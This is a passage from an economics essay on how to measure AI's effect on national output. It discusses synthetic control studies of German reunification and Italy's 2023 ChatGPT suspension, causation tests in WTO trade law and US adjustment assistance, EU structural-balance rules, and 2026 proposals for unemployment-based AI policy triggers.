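The same local losses are therefore compatible with a national gain or a national loss, depending on the assumed cost saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed a similar saving for robots, 30%, and got a national loss, so the rest of the model matters too. Huang's magnitudes are also hard to accept, because one more adopting firm per thousand raises national output by 2.3% to 5.5% in the model. Scaled up in proportion, adoption by another tenth of all firms would more than triple output. The exercise shows that the sign of the national effect can change, but a government could not use the size of the effect as a threshold.

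### Scaling up with national data

The alternative is to estimate the shared effect from how the whole economy changes over time. Economists could do this directly by comparing years of fast and slow adoption, but robots spread in one long rise while Chinese imports grew and the internet arrived, so economists cannot separate the effects of the three using national data for those years.

Wolf (2023), in *The Missing Intercept*, proposes using evidence from a better-studied kind of event, a change in government spending. Suppose economists estimate, by comparing households, that a tax rebate leads households to spend an extra $100 billion. The effect on the whole economy also depends on how everyone else responds to that extra demand. Wolf gives conditions under which the economy responds to extra private spending exactly as it does to extra government spending, a response economists have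 estimated many times. If $1 of government spending raises output by about $1, then the knock-on effects roughly cancel out and the missing intercept is close to zero. Wolf applies this method to the US tax rebates of 2008.

The method requires the two kinds of spending to have similar effects, but it doesn't require a complete model of the economy. The similarity is plausible for some effects of AI, since firms that build data centres add to demand much as a government does when it builds roads. It is much less plausible when AI makes legal advice cheaper, because that changes what the economy can produce, and a rise in government spending has no comparable effect.

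Matthes and colleagues have developed a statistical method that uses data on many groups over many periods to estimate the shared and group-level effects together. It still needs a credible source of variation, either between groups or over time, and it can estimate a shared effect only if conditions in the economy as a whole have varied enough. So far, there are four years of data on generative AI, covering a single wave of adoption.

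## Synthetic control: German reunification and Italy's ChatGPT suspension

When an event changes a whole country, researchers have only one treated case and often no other country that resembles it. Synthetic control combines several countries to create a closer match. *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2011; final version 2015) explains the method using the example of West Germany after reunification in 1990.

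### How the method works

The researcher starts with a donor pool of countries that the event did not affect and gives each donor a weight. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one. The researcher picks the weights that make the weighted average resemble the treated country as closely as possible before the event. This average is the synthetic control, and the gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect:

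effect in year t = treated country's outcome − (w₁ × donor 1's outcome + w₂ × donor 2's outcome + …)

The table works this through for three invented countries, with GDP per head in thousands of dollars. The event takes place after year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated country | 25 | 28 | 31 | 33 | 35 |
| Donor A | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| Donor B | 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 64 |
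| Synthetic control (0.75 × A + 0.25 × B) | 25 | 28 | 31 | 34 | 37 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

A mixture of three parts A to one part B matches the treated country exactly in the first three years, although neither donor resembles it alone. By year 5 the treated country is $2,000 per head poorer than the mixture, so the event reduced its income by about 5%. A difference-in-differences estimate that weights A and B equally would give a loss of $4,000, because the donors' simple average was already growing faster than the treated country, which violates the parallel trends assumption.

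In practice no mixture fits perfectly, and researchers match on several characteristics at once. They choose the mixture that minimises the sum of squared differences from the treated country across these characteristics, giving more weight to those that predict the outcome well.

The identifying assumption is that the mixture would have kept tracking the treated country without the event. Abadie and colleagues argue that a close match over many years makes this believable, because countries are unlikely to move together for decades unless the same forces, measured or not, drive them. A match over three years, as in the table, would be weak evidence.

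Ordinary regression also compares the treated country with a weighted average, but it allows negative weights, so it can extrapolate to a country unlike any of the donors without the researcher noticing. Synthetic control can't extrapolate this way. For example, no mixture of the other two countries could reproduce donor A, because A is the poorest of the three every year.

### West Germany without reunification

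In 1990, West German GDP per head was about three times that of East Germany, and many observers feared that reunification would be costly for the West. Abadie and colleagues used data for 1960–2003 and a pool of 16 other rich countries. Only five got a positive weight in the synthetic West Germany: Austria 0.42, the United States 0.22, Japan 0.16, Switzerland 0.11 and the Netherlands 0.09. A regression on the same data implicitly gives negative weights to Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain.

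The mixture resembled West Germany before 1990 much better than the average of all 16 donors did, according to the corrected figures in their *Erratum* (2025):

| Averages for the 1980s | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | All 16 donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head (dollars) | 15,809 | 15,802 | 15,038 |
| Trade as a share of GDP (%) | 56.8 | 56.9 | 35.3 |
| Inflation (%) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
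| Investment rate (%) | 27.0 | 27.0 | 25.7 |

Inflation fits worst because West Germany had the lowest rate in the sample, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member.

GDP per head in the real and synthetic West Germany stayed close for about two years after reunification, then diverged. The 2015 article estimated an average loss of about $1,600 per head a year from 1990 to 2003. By 2003, GDP per head was about 12% higher in the synthetic West Germany than in the real one.

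That estimate could be wrong if reunification also affected the donors. Austria, which has the largest weight, trades heavily with Germany. If the boom in eastern Germany raised Austrian GDP per head by 1%, the synthetic country would be about 0.4% too rich, and the estimated loss would be too large by about that much. If reunification hurt Austria, the estimated loss would be too small.

### Placebo tests

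With only one treated country, the usual formulas for a margin of error don't apply, so Abadie and colleagues used placebo tests, which apply the method where no effect should appear. In one, they set the date of reunification to 1975 instead of 1990. Synthetic West Germany still tracked the real one up to 1990, so the test showed no false effect.

In the other, they pretended that each donor in turn had reunified in 1990 and built a synthetic version of it from the rest. Some donors showed large gaps after 1990, but often before it too, because no mixture fitted them well. They therefore divided the typical size of each country's gap after 1990 by its typical size before. West Germany had the highest ratio of the 17 countries. A country picked at random would have a 1 in 17 chance, or 5.9%, of being the one with the highest ratio. With 16 donors the test cannot produce a lower probability,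 so it can never reach the 5% level researchers usually require.

Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, found that the GDP data were in each year's prices, not in constant 2002 dollars as the article stated. The percentage gap in any year is unaffected, because adjusting for inflation divides West Germany's GDP and the synthetic control's by the same price index. Abadie and colleagues acknowledged the error and reran the analysis with inflation removed in the *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (2025). The weights barely changed and West Germany still ranked first, but its ratio fell from roughly 15 to roughly 4. Adjusting for inflation enlarges the small errors of the 1960s, which makes the gap after 1990 look less exceptional.

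Francis's other criticisms are harder to answer. The article left out countries that did badly in the 1990s, such as Finland and Sweden, which had financial crises. Abadie and colleagues had already argued in the 2011 version that these countries would get no weight in the synthetic West Germany. But they would still count in the placebo test, where a country with a deep crisis in the early 1990s might well have outranked West Germany. Francis also recalculated real GDP using the prices of each year from 1960 to 2003 in turn. With 17 countries, a placebo result below 10% requires West Germany to rank first, which happened in only 8 of the 44 versions.

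*Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited* reached a milder conclusion. Its simulations always put synthetic West Germany well above the real one after 1990, but the placebo tests and the tests that drop one donor at a time gave ambiguous results. The evidence for a loss is therefore stronger than the evidence that the loss was exceptional. Ten years after publication, economists were still disputing the donor list and the price index, even though the case had 30 years of earlier data and a precisely dated event. A government that owed money because of such an estimate would immediately raise the same objections.

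### Italy loses ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded. Italy therefore lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks, while its neighbours kept it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the suspension, from an average of 2.4%. This drop is the source of the widely repeated claim that Italian developers' output halved. However, other measures of their activity did not change significantly, and neither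 did releases by users without an affiliation. Releases recovered within days, so some developers may have postponed them.

They used synthetic control to study how people evaded the block, with other EU countries as donors. The method works well here because those countries had no reason to react to an Italian ban. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a scale from 0 to 100 on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. The number of people using hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by nearly 10%.

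Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaces the first and reaches a different conclusion about output. They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. They found no overall effect on output, though the chance that a developer closed a reported problem on a given day fell by about a third. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they struggled to correct, but concede that it may just have distracted them.

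Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four weeks during it and four weeks after. Productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, fell 6.4% without ChatGPT, and beginners lost the most. Use of new programming languages fell 8.4%.

Programming work takes weeks, so the 6.4% result, which covers a longer window, is more informative than a comparison of a few days. But the two results also differ in their comparison countries and measures. Both studies probably overstate their precision, as the usual standard errors did for robots in Germany, because anything else that happened in Italy that April would have affected all Italian developers together. A placebo test across countries would avoid this problem but provide little evidence,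 because Italy would have a one in four chance of ranking first by luck with three comparison countries and a one in three chance with two.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ChatGPT block than those of less exposed firms. Share prices reflect many years of expected profits, so four weeks without ChatGPT could hardly account for a gap that large. Investors may have feared a lasting ban, or the more exposed shares may have lagged for other reasons. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that the block also made analysts' forecasts less accurate and widened the gap between buying and selling prices for shares.

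### Why the suspension says little about GDP

Few Italian firms could have lost much from the ChatGPT suspension in April 2023. Even in the third quarter of 2024, only about 11% of Italian firms with at least 50 employees used AI, according to *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, a policy brief from SUERF, a European association of economists and central bankers.

Suppose 5% of Italian output came from work done with ChatGPT, and this work became 6.4% less productive without it. Output would have fallen by 0.32% during the block and by about 0.1% over the quarter, since the block covered 4 of its 13 weeks. If half the users evaded the block, the quarterly loss would be 0.05%, too small to distinguish from ordinary error in quarterly GDP. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that the block did not cover.

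A short interruption also reveals little about a technology's effects as it spreads. Firms did not dismiss staff, redesign their work or cancel investments because of a four-week block. Similarly, the output a factory loses in a one-day power cut shows how much it depended on electricity that day, but doesn't show how much electricity changed manufacturing.

### Donors that use AI too

A synthetic control for AI would need countries without it. Since none exist, the donors' outcomes include part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure:

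estimated gap = effect on the treated country − weighted average of the effects on the donors

Suppose the event in the earlier table was the arrival of AI, and that by year 5 it had raised GDP per head by $2,000 in the treated country, $1,000 in donor A and $3,000 in donor B. The treated country's GDP per head would be $39,000 instead of $37,000, and the synthetic control's would be 0.75 × $29,000 + 0.25 × $67,000 = $38,500. The gap would be $500, a quarter of the true gain. If both donors had gained $2,000, the estimated effect would be zero. If AI had caused the donors to lose export markets, the gap would exceed the true gain.

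Countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, such as China, Russia and Iran, are the closest thing to an untreated group. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) compares 120 countries that had access with 27 that did not, using quarterly GitHub data from 2020 to early 2023. It uses difference-in-differences, synthetic control and a combination of the two called synthetic difference-in-differences. The combined method weights the untreated countries so that their trend before ChatGPT's release is parallel to that of the treated countries, without having to match its level. It also gives more weight to the earlier quarters in which the untreated countries' outcomes were most similar to their outcomes after the release.

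They found that access significantly increased the number of code uploads per person. But the data include only two quarters after ChatGPT's release, and the tool was available for just one month of the first. The countries without access also differ in ways that no weighting can fix. Russia, for instance, came under heavy sanctions after invading Ukraine in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release.

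People in those countries used ChatGPT anyway. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) uses a classifier to detect text edited by ChatGPT in the summaries of scientific preprints. The estimated share by August 2023 was about 22% in China and 11% in countries with legal access. Scientists writing in a second language have more reason to use a chatbot to polish their English, so the gap is probably smaller in other kinds of work. But if gains were proportional to use and these figures held for the whole economy, a comparison with China would make a beneficial technology look harmful.

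### Too few years and too many shocks

The German study had 30 years of data before the event and 13 after it, compared with four years after it for generative AI.

The years just before the release are also a poor basis for choosing weights, because the pandemic, the rise in energy prices after the invasion of Ukraine and higher interest rates hit countries to different degrees. A synthetic United States built mainly from European countries would have suffered more from expensive gas in 2022 and 2023 than the real one did, and a researcher could mistake the resulting gap for a gain from AI. Abadie and colleagues recommend excluding donors that suffered large shocks of their own, but that would leave few countries.

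Most people want an estimate for the United States, but it is among the hardest countries to match. In the 2011 version of the German study, the best synthetic Switzerland consisted entirely of the United States, because these were the two richest countries in the sample. Switzerland also had a large weight in the synthetic United States, so when the two diverged after 1990, they appeared to show effects with opposite signs. Most countries that now have higher GDP per head than the United States are small, and oil or multinationals' profits inflate the figures for several of them.

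The United States also has the largest AI developers and much of the world's investment in data centres. Synthetic difference-in-differences can allow for a permanent gap in income levels, but it needs a weighted average of countries that would have grown in parallel with the United States without AI. Nobody knows how to find one when US technology companies drive so much of the country's growth and sell AI to every donor country.

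### Regressions across countries

Some economists instead compare countries by how much they use AI. Katz and Jung (2026), in *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI*, counted visits to six AI services, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, in 67 countries. They estimated a production function in which this traffic can make workers more productive, and concluded that generative AI had raised GDP in the average country by 0.008% between late 2022 and mid-2025.

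The paper then checked the result with difference-in-differences. Almost every country got generative AI in the same quarter, which, according to the paper, left no representative control group. The paper therefore counted a country as treated only once its traffic passed a threshold.

| Country counts as treated above | Estimated effect on output per worker |
|---|---|
| 50 visits per 100 people | +9.0% (not statistically significant) |
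| 75 visits | +5.7% |
| 100 visits | +4.9% |
| 125 visits | +2.5% |

Katz and Jung present the second exercise as support for the first, since both show gains. But the significant estimates are 300 to 700 times as large as 0.008%, and the fact that they apply only to heavy users cannot explain a difference of that size. If a treaty obligation began once AI had raised productivity by 2%, the significant estimates would trigger it, while the 0.008% estimate would fall far short.

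The estimates also shrink as the threshold rises, even though heavier use should bring larger gains. Contaminated controls could explain this. With a threshold of 125, a country with 110 visits per 100 people counts as untreated, and any gains it has made reduce the estimate. But the pattern would also arise if countries with fast-growing economies happened to take up AI early and AI itself did little.

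*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, uses variation across industries as well as countries. It multiplies each industry's AI exposure, measured in the United States, by an International Monetary Fund score of each country's AI preparedness, and relates the product to growth from 2022 to 2023 in 16 industries and 56 economies. In a country with preparedness one standard deviation higher, highly exposed industries grew about two percentage points faster relative to less exposed ones.

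Two points is a lot for the first full year of ChatGPT. Well-prepared countries are mostly rich, and their finance and information industries may have grown faster for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or the recovery from the pandemic. The paper does not report the same regression for a year before ChatGPT, which would help show whether they had.

Gambacorta and colleagues also calculate how much growth each country would gain from the same rise in preparedness. Advanced economies gain 0.6 points more on average than Cambodia, the country with the smallest gain, and emerging economies gain 0.4 points more. These figures can be used to rank countries, but they don't include Cambodia's own gain or loss.

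### Could staggered access supply the controls?

If AI reaches some places before others, the places without it can serve as controls until they get it. The comparison then measures the effect of getting AI earlier. If one country gets a system in January and another in July, researchers can compare them for only six months and will miss any effect that takes longer to appear. Since firms can take years to reorganise, the most important effects would probably appear after the last control had also gained access to AI.

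Countries where an AI system is delayed make the weakest controls, since people there can use a VPN or a rival product. Industries where it is delayed make somewhat better controls, because a regulator can stop hospitals, for example, from using it. But regulators hold back some industries because those industries differ from others, and the differences also affect growth.

Firms are more promising because there are thousands of them, so researchers can build a synthetic control for each adopter from firms that have not yet adopted. *The Innovation Tax* uses a similar approach with US banks. But firms choose when to adopt. A company that sells an AI system could solve this by randomly choosing which customers on a waiting list get it first. This would give a credible estimate of the effect on adopters relative to firms still waiting, but part of that effect could be business taken from those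 firms.

A government could go further and subsidise AI for all firms in randomly chosen regions, then extend the subsidy to the other regions two years later. Comparing whole regions would capture most local spillovers, as in the robot studies, but not the missing intercept. Firms in the waiting regions could still buy AI at full price, and the government would have to choose the regions before the technology had spread everywhere.

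## Causation tests in trade law and EU budget rules

Some laws already make a tariff, a benefit or a budget limit depend on an estimate of what caused an economic change. Under world trade law, a government may protect an industry from a surge of imports only if it shows that they have injured the industry. In the United States, workers could claim help if imports had contributed to the loss of their jobs. In the European Union (EU), a country's deficit limit depended for years on an estimate of how much its economy could produce, which nobody can observe. People with money at stake challenged the estimates in each case, and they would do the same if a law depended on AI's effect on the economy.

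### Separating imports from other causes

A safeguard is a temporary tariff or quota that a government imposes when a surge in imports seriously injures a domestic industry. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards, which took effect in 1995, limits these measures. Under Article 4.2(b), a government must first demonstrate a causal link between increased imports and serious injury. If other factors are hurting the industry at the same time, "such injury shall not be attributed to increased imports". Lawyers call this the non-attribution rule.

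A dispute over wheat gluten first clarified the rule. In June 1998 the United States began limiting gluten imports, and the EU complained. A WTO panel ruled that imports had to be enough to cause serious injury on their own. On appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading in December 2000. It held that an authority must separate the effects of imports from those of other factors, assign the injury accordingly, and then decide whether there is a "genuine and substantial" causal relationship between imports and the injury.

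Suppose a recession cuts an industry's sales by 20%, imports cut them by another 10%, and only a loss of 25% or more counts as serious injury. The government could not impose a tariff under the panel's reading. It could under the Appellate Body's reading if it showed that imports caused the 10% and that this contribution was substantial. The Appellate Body never set a numerical threshold for "substantial".

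Timing alone ruled out one rival cause. Bakers buy more gluten when the wheat harvest is low in protein, and the EU argued that the US investigators should have examined this. But the only unusual harvest was in 1993 and it raised gluten prices only in 1994, while imports surged in 1996 and 1997. The main rivals to AI are harder to rule out by timing, since US interest rates began to rise just eight months before ChatGPT's release.

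The United States lost the gluten case partly because its International Trade Commission, which investigates injury, had not dealt adequately with the extra capacity American producers had built. USITC's *Wheat Gluten* (2001) reports the Commission's second analysis. The commissioners used only evidence from before their original vote in January 1998, unanimously reached the same conclusion and explained it at greater length. They added that the new analysis set no new standard for future cases.

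Part of the longer explanation concerned accounting, because factories make gluten and starch in one process and the profit on gluten depends on how a company divides the shared costs. The Commission sent staff to the factories and had an auditor spend two days at the largest producer. But the companies' cost methods were confidential, and the United States and the EU could not agree on terms for showing them to the WTO panel. The Appellate Body said it deplored the American refusal to provide the information. A government would face the same difficulty if its evidence on AI came from the private records of employers or AI developers.

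In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on US import limits on lamb from Australia and New Zealand. US law allows such limits only if imports are a "substantial cause" of injury, meaning an important cause that is no less important than any other. The US International Trade Commission had compared imports with six other factors, one at a time, and concluded that none was more important. The Appellate Body held that this ranking did not satisfy the non-attribution rule. If seven causes contributed to the injury, imports could rank first while accounting for only 15% of it.

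One of the six factors was the end of a federal wool subsidy, which had provided 15% to 20% of lamb producers' profits. The Commission had written that losing the subsidy "hurt" producers, without estimating how much. The Appellate Body wanted at least some assessment of the size of that harm, but stressed that the Agreement does not prescribe a method for making one.

### Steel, and the record of defeats

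In March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of 8% to 30% on ten groups of steel products, and eight governments complained. On appeal, the United States urged the WTO's Appellate Body to rule on causation so that it would know how to comply. The Appellate Body declined in its report, *United States* (2003), because all ten measures already failed on other grounds. It pointed to its earlier rulings for guidance.

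The Appellate Body did rule that imports from countries exempt from the tariffs count as another cause, whose effects the Commission must separate out. The United States had exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan. For stainless steel rod, imports from these countries were close to zero. The Commission had found that leaving out Canada and Mexico would change nothing, and had separately found the same for Israel and Jordan. The Appellate Body ruled against the Commission for not making one finding that left out all four, while conceding that such a finding might have made no practical difference.

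The rules allowed more disagreement among experts. According to the WTO's summary of the case, the Appellate Body allowed a decision to rest on several findings instead of one. Different commissioners could therefore support the same tariff for different reasons.

The lower WTO panel in the steel case expected that an industry's decline would normally coincide with the rise in imports. A government could argue that the injury appeared later, but it had to explain the delay with data, and the precedent the panel cited involved a lag of at most a year. Under such a test, a court in 1910 would have had trouble finding that electricity had any effect on factory productivity. If the court accepted lags of 20 years instead, a claimant could blame almost any later change on electricity.

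By the end of 2003 the Appellate Body had decided six cases under the Agreement, and the government that had imposed the safeguard lost all of them. *United States Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*, an article in *World Trade Review*, calls the legal requirements largely incoherent and concludes that any government whose safeguard is challenged faces near-certain defeat. In 2021, however, a panel rejected every claim China brought against a US safeguard on solar panels. China appealed, but the Appellate Body had lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019.

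The WTO rulings against these measures also came slowly. The United States withdrew the steel tariffs in December 2003, after 21 months, and WTO rules did not require it to compensate exporters for the sales they had already lost. The gluten quotas lasted their full three years. A government could therefore act on a weak estimate and keep most of the benefit. Any treaty that lets a state act first and defend its estimate later carries the same risk.

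### A decomposition with numbers

Economists had been working on the separation problem since the 1980s, because the American test also requires a comparison of causes. In *Imports as a cause of injury* (1986), Gene Grossman of Princeton University developed a statistical method and applied it to the US steel industry, which had asked for protection. Grossman found that imports did not justify protection for 1976–83, the period in the industry's petition, but the results for 1979–83 were less clear. The choice of starting year affected the answer, as with the recent US productivity pickup.

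In a paper for the FTC, the US competition regulator, and in a 1988 journal article, Kenneth Kelly proposed a method that needs less data. Douglas Irwin, a trade economist at Dartmouth College, recommended it in 2003 as a way to meet the WTO's rule.

Imports are partly a result of other changes. If a strike closes domestic factories, for example, imports rise to fill the gap, although they did not cause the closures. Economists therefore look for shifts in three underlying forces: buyers' demand, domestic producers' costs and foreign supply.

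Take an invented market in which imports have 25% of sales. Over a few years the price falls by 10%, domestic output falls by 14% and imports rise by 14%, so total sales fall by 7%. Suppose that when the price falls by 1%, buyers purchase 0.5% more, and domestic and foreign producers each supply 1% less. The shifts then follow from what the fall in price alone would have done:

- The lower price alone would have cut domestic output by 10%. It fell by 14%, so higher costs reduced domestic supply by 4%.
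- The lower price alone would have cut imports by 10%. They rose by 14%, so foreign supply expanded by 24%.
- The lower price alone would have raised purchases by 5%. They fell by 7%, so demand weakened by 12%.

The next step is to find how much each shift moved the price. A 1% fall in price closes a gap between supply and demand of 1.5% of the market, because buyers take 0.5% more and producers supply 1% less. Weaker demand left a gap of 12%, which lowered the price and domestic output by 8% each. The 24% shift in foreign supply, which makes up a quarter of the market, added 6% to total supply and lowered the price and domestic output by 4% each. Higher domestic costs cut domestic output by 4% directly, but they also raised the price enough to restore 2%.

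The second column of the table gives these results. The third uses the same price and quantity data but assumes foreign producers respond five times as strongly to price.

| Contribution to the change in domestic output | Foreign supply falls 1% when the price falls 1% | Foreign supply falls 5% when the price falls 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker demand | −8.0% | −4.8% |
| Larger foreign supply | −4.0% | −6.4% |
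| Higher domestic costs | −2.0% | −2.8% |
| Total | −14.0% | −14.0% |

In the second column, demand is the largest cause, so the American test would rule out a tariff. In the third, foreign supply is the largest cause, so American law would allow one. Both columns separate the causes as the WTO's rule requires, so the rule would not determine which column to use. The choice depends on how strongly foreign suppliers respond to prices, which economists can estimate only with a wide margin of error.

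A decomposition like this is still better than the Commission's single word about the wool subsidy, because an opponent can see the disputed number and test what happens when it changes. But it treats imported and domestic goods as identical, and its three contributions add up exactly only when the changes are small.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme of income support and retraining for workers who lost jobs to imports, eventually set a lower standard of proof. When Congress created it in 1962, workers had to show that tariff cuts were the major cause of higher imports, and that those imports were the major cause of their unemployment. Officials approved no petition until 1969. The Trade Act of 1974 dropped the link to tariff cuts and required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the job losses, which it defined as "important but not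 necessarily more important than any other cause".

In 1980, two agencies applied the two American standards to the same slump in the car industry and reached opposite results. Fuel prices had jumped, a recession had begun and buyers were turning to small Japanese cars. The Labor Department certified large numbers of car workers for assistance, and the programme's spending rose to about $1.6 billion that year. In November the International Trade Commission voted three to two against protecting the industry, because the majority judged that falling demand had done more harm than imports. Both agencies may have been right about the facts, since the legal standards differed.

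Officials applied the assistance test one workplace at a time. A group of three or more workers, a union, or the employer could petition. Labor Department investigators checked whether the firm had cut jobs, whether its sales or output had fallen, and whether competing imports had contributed importantly. Under later versions of the law, workers could also qualify if the firm moved production abroad.

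To judge the role of imports, investigators often surveyed the firm's customers. Suppose a factory's sales fall by 100 machines a year. Its customers report that they now buy 30 of those machines from abroad and 40 from other American firms, and no longer buy the remaining 30 at all. An investigator could reasonably certify the workers based on the 30 imported machines, without a model of the economy. The answer is rough, because some of those customers might have left anyway, and the American rivals may have won their 40 sales by using cheap imported parts. But an official can collect the evidence within weeks, and a worker can understand it.

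Identical groups of workers could still get different decisions depending on which investigator handled their petition. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied the programme in 2018 using the fact that petitions went to investigators more or less at random and that some investigators approved more of them than others. Workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers whose petitions failed.

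Some refusals came from narrow readings of the law. The Labor Department turned down former employees of BMC Software because it held that their software was not an "article", then certified them after they sued. The US Court of International Trade criticised the department's handling of the case in 2006. The law gave officials 40 days to decide, but petitions surged when Congress opened the programme to service workers in 2009, during a recession, and decisions took months.

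Assistance also reached few of the people whom imports had hurt. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated in 2013 that government transfers rose by about $58 per head in areas where imports from China had risen by an extra $1,000 per worker. Trade Adjustment Assistance provided about 23 cents of the $58, and disability, retirement and medical benefits provided most of the rest. A test that begins with one firm's lost customers would also miss knock-on losses like those in the US robot study, such as a café that closes when the factory does.

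The Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers on 1 July 2022, when the programme's legal authority expired. Workers already certified kept their benefits. Congress had not renewed the programme amid a wider disagreement over trade policy, in which the quality of the causal test was not the main issue.

A similar test for AI could probably establish whether an employer used the technology, since coworkers in Denmark gave closely matching answers about their employer's AI policy. Identifying the people who lost out would be harder. Trade Adjustment Assistance began with a group of workers who had lost their jobs or were about to. But the shortfall among young Americans in AI-exposed occupations comes from firms hiring fewer of them, and a graduate whom no firm hired has no employer to name in a petition.

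### The EU's structural balance

EU budget rules depended on an estimate for a whole economy. Tax receipts fall and spending on unemployment benefits rises in a recession, so a government can run a deficit without having become less careful. To allow for this, the EU set targets for the structural balance, the budget balance a country would have if its economy were producing at its normal capacity. Economists call that capacity potential output, and the percentage by which actual output exceeds it the output gap. As percentages of GDP:

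structural balance = budget balance − 0.5 × output gap − one-off items

The 0.5 is a rough EU average for how much the budget improves when output rises by 1%. For example, a country with a deficit of 2% of GDP and output 3% below potential has a structural deficit of 0.5%, since the slump explains the other 1.5 points. A treaty signed in 2012 barred most euro countries from setting a structural deficit target above 0.5%. If economists later decide that output was only 1% below potential, the structural deficit becomes 1.5% and the country has missed the target, even though its spending and taxes have not changed.

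The European Commission estimates potential output with the equation used in growth accounting, giving labour a weight of 0.65 and capital 0.35. It replaces actual TFP with a smoothed trend, and actual employment with the level consistent with stable wage growth. Because neither can be observed, the Commission infers both from past data and its own forecasts, so each new forecast can change its estimates for earlier years.

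Spain had a budget surplus of about 2% of GDP in 2007, at the end of a housing boom. Its target was a balanced structural budget. Estimates at the time put output close to potential, so the structural surplus was also estimated at about 2% and Spain seemed to be well within the rules. Estimates made after the crash put 2007 output well above potential, because the boom now looked temporary. Spain's budget balance changes by about 0.6% of GDP for each 1% change in output, which is more than the average. If output was 4% above potential, the structural balance would have been 2 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.4% of GDP, and Spain would have missed its target.

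The estimates had made the rules too loose during the boom, and in the slump they made them too strict. Unemployment in Spain rose from about 8% in 2007 to about 26% in 2013, and the Commission's estimate of the normal unemployment rate rose with it. If that estimate goes up from 18% to 20%, normal employment falls from 82% to 80% of the workforce, a drop of 2.4%, and potential output falls by 0.65 × 2.4 = 1.6%. The economy then seems closer to capacity, so the estimated structural deficit grows by 0.6 × 1.6, or about 1% of GDP. That is twice the 0.5-point improvement that the rules normally required each year.

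Spain was an extreme case, but revisions were large elsewhere too. Economists at Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, calculated in 2016 that the typical revision to the yearly change in a country's structural balance was larger than the yearly improvement the rules required, half a point of GDP.

A single official estimator narrowed disputes but did not prevent them. National governments had agreed the method with the Commission in advance, so no country could submit its own estimate, and they argued about the details of the method instead. In 2013 government experts considered a change to the estimate of normal unemployment that would have reduced Spain's structural deficit, and it quickly became a political question. In March 2016 the finance ministers of eight euro countries, including Italy and Spain, asked the Commission to revise how it calculated potential output. Their criticisms had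 merit, but a change would also have given several of them more room to spend.

The EU changed its budget rules in 2024, mainly because governments do not control the structural balance and nobody can observe it. Each country now agrees a path for its net spending over four or five years, or up to seven if it commits to reforms and investment. Net spending excludes interest, spending on EU programmes that the EU's own funds cover, and the part of unemployment benefits that varies with the economy. It also subtracts revenue from new tax measures, so a government can spend more and stay on its path if it raises taxes. The Commission records how far each country departs from its path, and a large enough gap can lead to a penalty procedure.

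The Commission still uses potential output to calculate how much a country can spend if its debt is to fall, but the estimate is now applied when the spending path is set. If the Commission revises potential output two years later, a government that kept to its path has still complied. However, a bad initial estimate can stay in place for years and may leave the country on a path that is too loose or too strict.

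The reform also left one smaller counterfactual in the yearly check. To subtract the revenue from a new tax, the Commission has to compare what the government collected with what it would have collected without the tax. If a country raises its fuel duty by 10% and drivers buy less fuel, part of the drop in sales may come from the tax and part from high oil prices, so officials have to estimate the split.

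## Proposed economic triggers for AI policy

During 2026, AI companies and politicians proposed policies that would take effect once AI's disruption of the US economy reached some threshold. Congress has enacted none of them. The proposals differ in what they would measure and whether they would require an estimate of AI's share of the change.

### The proposals

Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June with three tiers, which depend mainly on the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would set up investment accounts for all Americans and top up the pay of people who had to take worse jobs. At about 10%, it would lengthen unemployment benefits and support people who had used them up or could not find a first job. Anthropic says it would also support rules at this tier that slow the pace at which firms displace workers, provided the rules applied to every firm. The top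 tier begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks" and calls for lasting income support and new taxes, though Anthropic does not yet advocate specific ones.

The highest level is ambiguous because US unemployment peaked at 10.8% in 1982, 14.8% in April 2020 and roughly 25% in 1933. More importantly, the framework is about disruption caused by AI, but the unemployment rate measures unemployment from any cause. Since monthly records began in 1948, the rate has reached 10% in 1982–83, in October 2009 and in the spring and summer of 2020, and AI caused none of these episodes. Longer-lasting unemployment benefits would have helped in all three, but rules to slow AI adoption would not have addressed the banking crisis behind the unemployment of 2009.

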